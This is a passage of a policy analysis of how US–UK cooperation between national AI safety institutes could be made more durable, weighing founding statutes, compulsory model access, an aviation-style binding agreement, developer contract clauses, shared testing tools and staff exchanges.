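Low stakes explain much of why this cooperation has lasted. Kendall noted in April 2026 that the United States is home to the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company makes the models that the White House was guarding in September 2026. A new Canadian prime minister who disliked the British partnership could have saved a million dollars and a few researchers' time by ending it, but would have won little support for doing so.

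The most serious US–UK interruption was in access to unreleased models, the fifth level of durability. None of the other pairs of countries is known to have had such access together, so their record can't show how that kind of cooperation would fare under a new government. It is better evidence about the lower levels. South Korea is the most useful case, because its institute kept testing with foreign partners after power passed between bitter opponents.

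But low stakes do not guarantee that work continues. Politicians have no reason to end a partnership when little depends on it, but busy officials have no strong reason to do the work either. The United States seems to have stayed out of two of the Network's exercises, even though they were cheap and used public models. Britain and Canada would have risked almost nothing by exchanging staff, but more than two years after promising to arrange it, they were still exploring the idea.

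Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and South Korea's institute has arranged to evaluate Anthropic's models. If that arrangement expands to unreleased models, the White House could ask Anthropic to delay South Korea's access, as it did with Britain's.

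## What would make the cooperation harder to undo?

The US–UK cooperation has had two serious setbacks, which call for different remedies. In December 2025 the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal over a trade dispute, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute. The two governments could have avoided the suspension by leaving out the clause that ties the deal to trade, as the United States did in its deal with Japan a month after the UK one. The halt in access is much harder to guard against, because Washington has power over American companies whatever it promises Britain. Most proposals for firmer cooperation would therefore have helped less in September 2026 than their supporters might hope.

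### Founding the institutes in law

Neither institute was created by statute. A commerce secretary could probably abolish the American one by memo, and Andy Burnham moved the British one to another department two days after taking office. If both were established in law, a new government would need the legislature's consent to close them, and their staff could cite legal duties that stay in force when ministers change.

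Authorising the US institute in law has support from both parties in Congress. Senator Todd Young's office announced a Senate bill in February that would do so (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but it did not become law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a much larger draft bill, which would have authorised $100 million a year for the institute, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

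The sponsors divided most of that draft among eleven bills. On 25 June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the one that would establish the institute in law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but the bill provides only $20 million a year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". He proposed restoring the $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the right amount was.

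Under the 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the institute's director "may share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar institutes, except those in hostile countries. This would give the partnership with Britain a basis in American law, but it would not require the director to cooperate. The law would expire after five years, so if Congress passed it soon, it would cover the presidential handover of January 2029 but lapse before the one in 2033.

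The bill's most useful provision for Britain could be the one that would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. In the summer of 2026, that would have put someone with British contacts in the meetings about who could have new models, though that person might not have had much influence there.

Congress has had little success overseeing the institute without a law. In August 2026 it began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News. The institute still wasn't publishing in November. The House bill wouldn't guarantee publication, because it lets the director decide whether to publish test results.

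*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A unanimous committee vote suggests that few members of Congress oppose the institute itself, but the combined bill has more opponents because the original draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build AI models.

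A founding law would mainly protect against a new commerce secretary closing the US institute, a small office that few people would miss. It would not have prevented either setback, because the trade suspension left the institute in existence and the 2026 request went to the developers from a different office. A statute also does not fully protect an agency from a determined president. Congress had recognised the foreign aid agency USAID in law in 1998, and the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025.

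### A legal power to require access

The UK institute can test models only with developers' permission. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, objects that the institute cannot compel companies to engage with it or to act on a serious risk it finds. A legal power of access would let the institute demand a model and let the government punish a developer that refused.

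Labour originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. It postponed the bill in 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid putting off investors, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report. Britain therefore had no legal claim to the models in September 2026, partly because it had wanted to please Washington. The broader bill that ministers promised instead has not appeared under Keir Starmer or Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

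Pressure for a law has grown. A Commons committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It wants a separate regulator to hold enforcement powers, with the institute supplying technical evidence. That division makes sense because developers may tell a tester things they would hide from a regulator.

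Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took the opposite approach in his amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let the institute itself set standards for some frontier systems, inspect them and have them suspended. It would apply only where a system threatened the networks behind essential services. Lord Tarassenko has also tabled amendments on the institute's powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

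Ministers have not adopted either plan. Their own AI amendment of 19 October is meant to help them understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said only that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

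A British law would only partly bind American developers. Parliament can make access to the British market conditional on testing, and it can regulate offices and staff in Britain. It has the most power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, so there were no British sales to make conditional on testing. The EU's AI Act has the same limit. It lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse, but only if the developer puts the model on the European market.

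The government's amendments to the cyber security bill show how a country can put pressure on suppliers based abroad. Ministers could forbid operators of essential services, on national security grounds, to use a supplier's product. The order would bind the British customer, so it would not matter where the supplier was based. A developer that wanted to sell to British hospitals or power companies would have a good reason to let the institute test its models, though still no duty to do so.

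A developer might also face contradictory orders. If the British government required Anthropic to hand over a model and American export controls forbade it, the company would obey the US government because it has more to lose there. Britain's dispute with Apple is a discouraging precedent. Early in 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted customer data. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers, American officials protested, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Newspapers reported a narrower order that autumn.

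Compulsory access would not have helped with the trade suspension and might have made it worse, since the Americans were already complaining about British digital rules. It probably would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It could have helped with models that companies planned to sell in Britain, such as Claude Opus 5.5, by giving the companies a legal reason to resist an informal request from the White House.

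An American law on access could make Britain's position worse. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump's June order made early access for the American government voluntary and capped it at 30 days. If the British still had to wait for the Americans to finish, a compulsory review of up to 60 days could leave them almost no time before a launch.

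### A binding agreement, on the pattern of aviation safety

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how far to rely on foreign testing, because repeating all of another regulator's tests would be slow and expensive. The United States and the EU dealt with this in a binding agreement signed in June 2008. On the American side it is an executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to vote on it. The main text contains the general duties, annexes cover subjects such as certification and maintenance, and the regulators keep the finer detail in working procedures that they can revise themselves.

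The European and American aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, accept much of each other's work. When one approves a simple part or a minor design change, the other generally accepts the approval without a technical review. For a new aircraft, the second regulator still issues its own certificate, but it concentrates on new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. Each regulator also relies largely on the other's inspections of repair shops.

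The regulators assess each other's competence before an annex applies. Afterwards, they audit samples of each other's work and report important changes in their rules. A joint board deals with disagreements. Either side can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings or end the agreement by written notice. Each also keeps the right to act at once if it sees a danger.

EASA used that freedom in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, a day before the FAA did. It then carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. The agreement survived this public loss of confidence, the American tariffs on Airbus aircraft that began in October 2019, and four changes of party in the White House since the signing.

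| | US–EU aviation safety | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| What each side accepts | Approvals of simple parts and minor changes; much of the work on new aircraft | Results of agreed tests, such as a set of cyber challenges |
| Technical detail | Annexes and working procedures | Annexes on test methods and on handling secret results |
| Checks on trust | Audits and samples of each other's work | Each institute reruns a sample of the other's tests |
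| Emergencies | Either side can ground an aircraft at once | Either side can delay sharing a model, with reasons and an end date |
| Ending it | Written notice | Written notice |

A separate agreement like this would probably have protected AI testing from the trade suspension, just as the aviation agreement kept working despite the tariffs on aircraft. It would have been less effective against the access halt, because Washington would surely have insisted on a national security exception and could have used it in September 2026. But Washington would have had to invoke the exception openly, and Britain could have complained to a joint board. Having that board would have been a real gain, since Narayan spent several weeks finding people to talk to.

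The comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. Boeing and Airbus need foreign approval to sell aircraft, so they have a strong interest in preserving the agreement. AI developers need no approval from either institute and would save much less from such an agreement. AI tests are also less mature. Three institutes that gave the same Llama model the same reading test got quite different scores. Institutes would be unwise to promise to accept each other's results before they can explain such gaps.

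No talks on a binding US–UK testing agreement are publicly known. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants a much wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that the G20 group of large economies would sign in November 2027, and the UK institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Agreed standards would be a good basis for technical annexes. The Commons committee also wants ministers to assess the options for a treaty and to seek cooperation on model access through the G20.

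President Trump is an obvious obstacle. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His administration has already signed a narrow agreement with Britain between the two countries' testing bodies, so that kind of agreement might interest him more than a worldwide compact.

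### Promises in the developers' contracts

Governments could also put the commitment in the contracts that give institutes access to models. A developer that agreed to let one institute test its model would consent in advance to sharing the model, or at least the results, with named partner institutes. The 2024 memorandum lets the institutes share information only as far as their contracts allow, so a single clause could allow much of the cooperation the governments have already said they intend.

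No prominent campaign supports this idea, and the public can't see whether any current contract contains such a clause. The nearest public promise, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is weak. They said they would take account of evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies that those governments considered appropriate. Under that wording, the White House could exclude the UK institute by not considering it appropriate.

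A better clause would name the institute and allow an exception only where the law forbids sharing. The White House's request in September 2026 was not a law, so under such a clause Anthropic and OpenAI could have replied that they needed a formal order before they could break their contracts. The administration had the power to issue one, and it had used export controls against Anthropic in June. But an order takes longer than a request, needs an official's signature and can be challenged in court. Some officials might have decided that delaying a few British testers was not worth the trouble.

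The clause would not have guaranteed access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to keep the White House happy, and Britain was very unlikely to sue a company whose cooperation it needed. Each extra recipient of an unreleased model also adds a risk of leaks, so a developer might give both institutes less time with the model or a weaker version. Even so, the clause is probably the easiest safeguard against an interruption like that of September 2026, because it needs no legislation and the governments and developers could add it the next time they renegotiate. It would not have affected the trade suspension, which did not involve the developers.

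### Shared tools and staff

Inspect, the UK institute's software for building and running AI evaluations, has been open source since May 2024, so anyone can use or change it without permission. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use it. If two institutes write their tests in the same software, each can run the other's tests with little extra work, and differences in their scores are easier to trace.

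Shared software, such as Britain's Inspect, is the hardest form of cooperation to cancel. A new government could order its testers to stop talking to their British counterparts, but they would still have the code. However, an institute that can keep using the tools after a break also loses less by breaking off. Britain also bears most of the cost of maintaining Inspect. In return, it gets influence over how others test, and outside users find faults for free.

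Staff exchanges would create a stronger tie, since a government that ended them would have to send people home and do without their work. The governments have promised or considered exchanges in several agreements, but there is little public evidence that any have taken place. The House bill would allow them on the American side. Export controls could still limit what visiting staff see. The June 2026 controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British tester on loan to the US institute would presumably have lost access to Mythos too.

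Sharing findings from incidents might be easier. According to Telecompaper, the British government plans to restrict international information sharing under its cyber security bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. The United States would still qualify as a Five Eyes member.

Neither tools nor exchanges would have prevented the trade suspension or the access halt. They mostly help the institutes carry on with other work during a break and restart quickly afterwards.

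### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded from the September interruption that the UK institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that does not depend on seeing models before release. For example, it could help British firms that test AI systems by developing Inspect into an industry standard and by helping to set requirements for testers of critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements.

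They also want the institute to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and verification, including ways for countries or companies to check one another's claims about their AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could more easily act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. Burnham's offer to make the institute's expertise available to other countries is consistent with that role.

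This proposal would have made the access halt less damaging, though it would not have prevented either setback. An institute with several lines of work can wait a few weeks for a model without losing its purpose. The proposal also gives the two institutes something safe to do together, like their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The institute could lose a lot by taking the new work too far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warned against overstretching its technical staff, and acknowledged that the commercial role would need a political decision to widen its remit. Early testing has also given Britain most of its standing in Washington. If the institute stopped asking for early access, it would be safer from American interruptions but would have much less to lose. The new work therefore makes sense as insurance, while early testing remains the institute's main job.

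### The case against firmer arrangements

Testing methods become outdated quickly, so a detailed agreement could oblige the institutes to run tests that no longer reveal anything. OpenAI's models completed the UK institute's hardest cyberattack test the first time the institute used it. A treaty that named this test would have been out of date almost as soon as it was signed. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by leaving technical details open to revision. The House bill, for example, leaves the director to define which systems count as frontier systems and to update the definition. The aviation agreement keeps its technical detail in documents that the regulators can revise.

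Slow negotiation is a more serious objection. The US–EU aviation agreement took effect in May 2011, 34 months after it was signed, even though the regulators had decades of experience to draw on. The US–UK memorandum on AI testing took effect at once in April 2024. If the two governments had chosen an agreement like the aviation one instead, the institutes might still have been waiting for permission to start in December 2026, 32 months later. The governments could avoid this delay by keeping the memorandum in force while they negotiated.

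A binding text also gives opponents something to attack. In 2009, before the aviation agreement had taken effect, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required American inspectors to visit foreign repair shops twice a year. The EU objected that this would undermine the agreement. Few politicians have noticed the AI memorandum, which has probably helped it survive. Supporters who asked Congress or Parliament to strengthen it would have to draw attention to it while the American president is ridiculing international guardrails.

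The hardest objection to answer is that a government may have good security reasons to delay sharing. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, officials can reasonably want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad sees the model. They may also doubt whether an ally can keep the model secure. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools. The department has nothing to do with the institute's security, but an American official who wanted a reason for caution could easily cite the attack. An agreement that ruled out any delay would be a bad one, and Washington would not sign it.

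The governments could instead agree to limit delays. The home government could hold a model back from its partner for up to 30 days, the limit in Trump's June order. After that, a named official would have to renew the delay in writing, with reasons that the partner's cleared staff could read. If this rule had applied to Mythos 5.1 from its release on 1 September, the British would have received either the model or a written refusal by 1 October. They waited until about 11 October for news that the restriction was over, so the rule might have saved them only ten days. But they would have known the deadline from the start and could have planned their testing around it.
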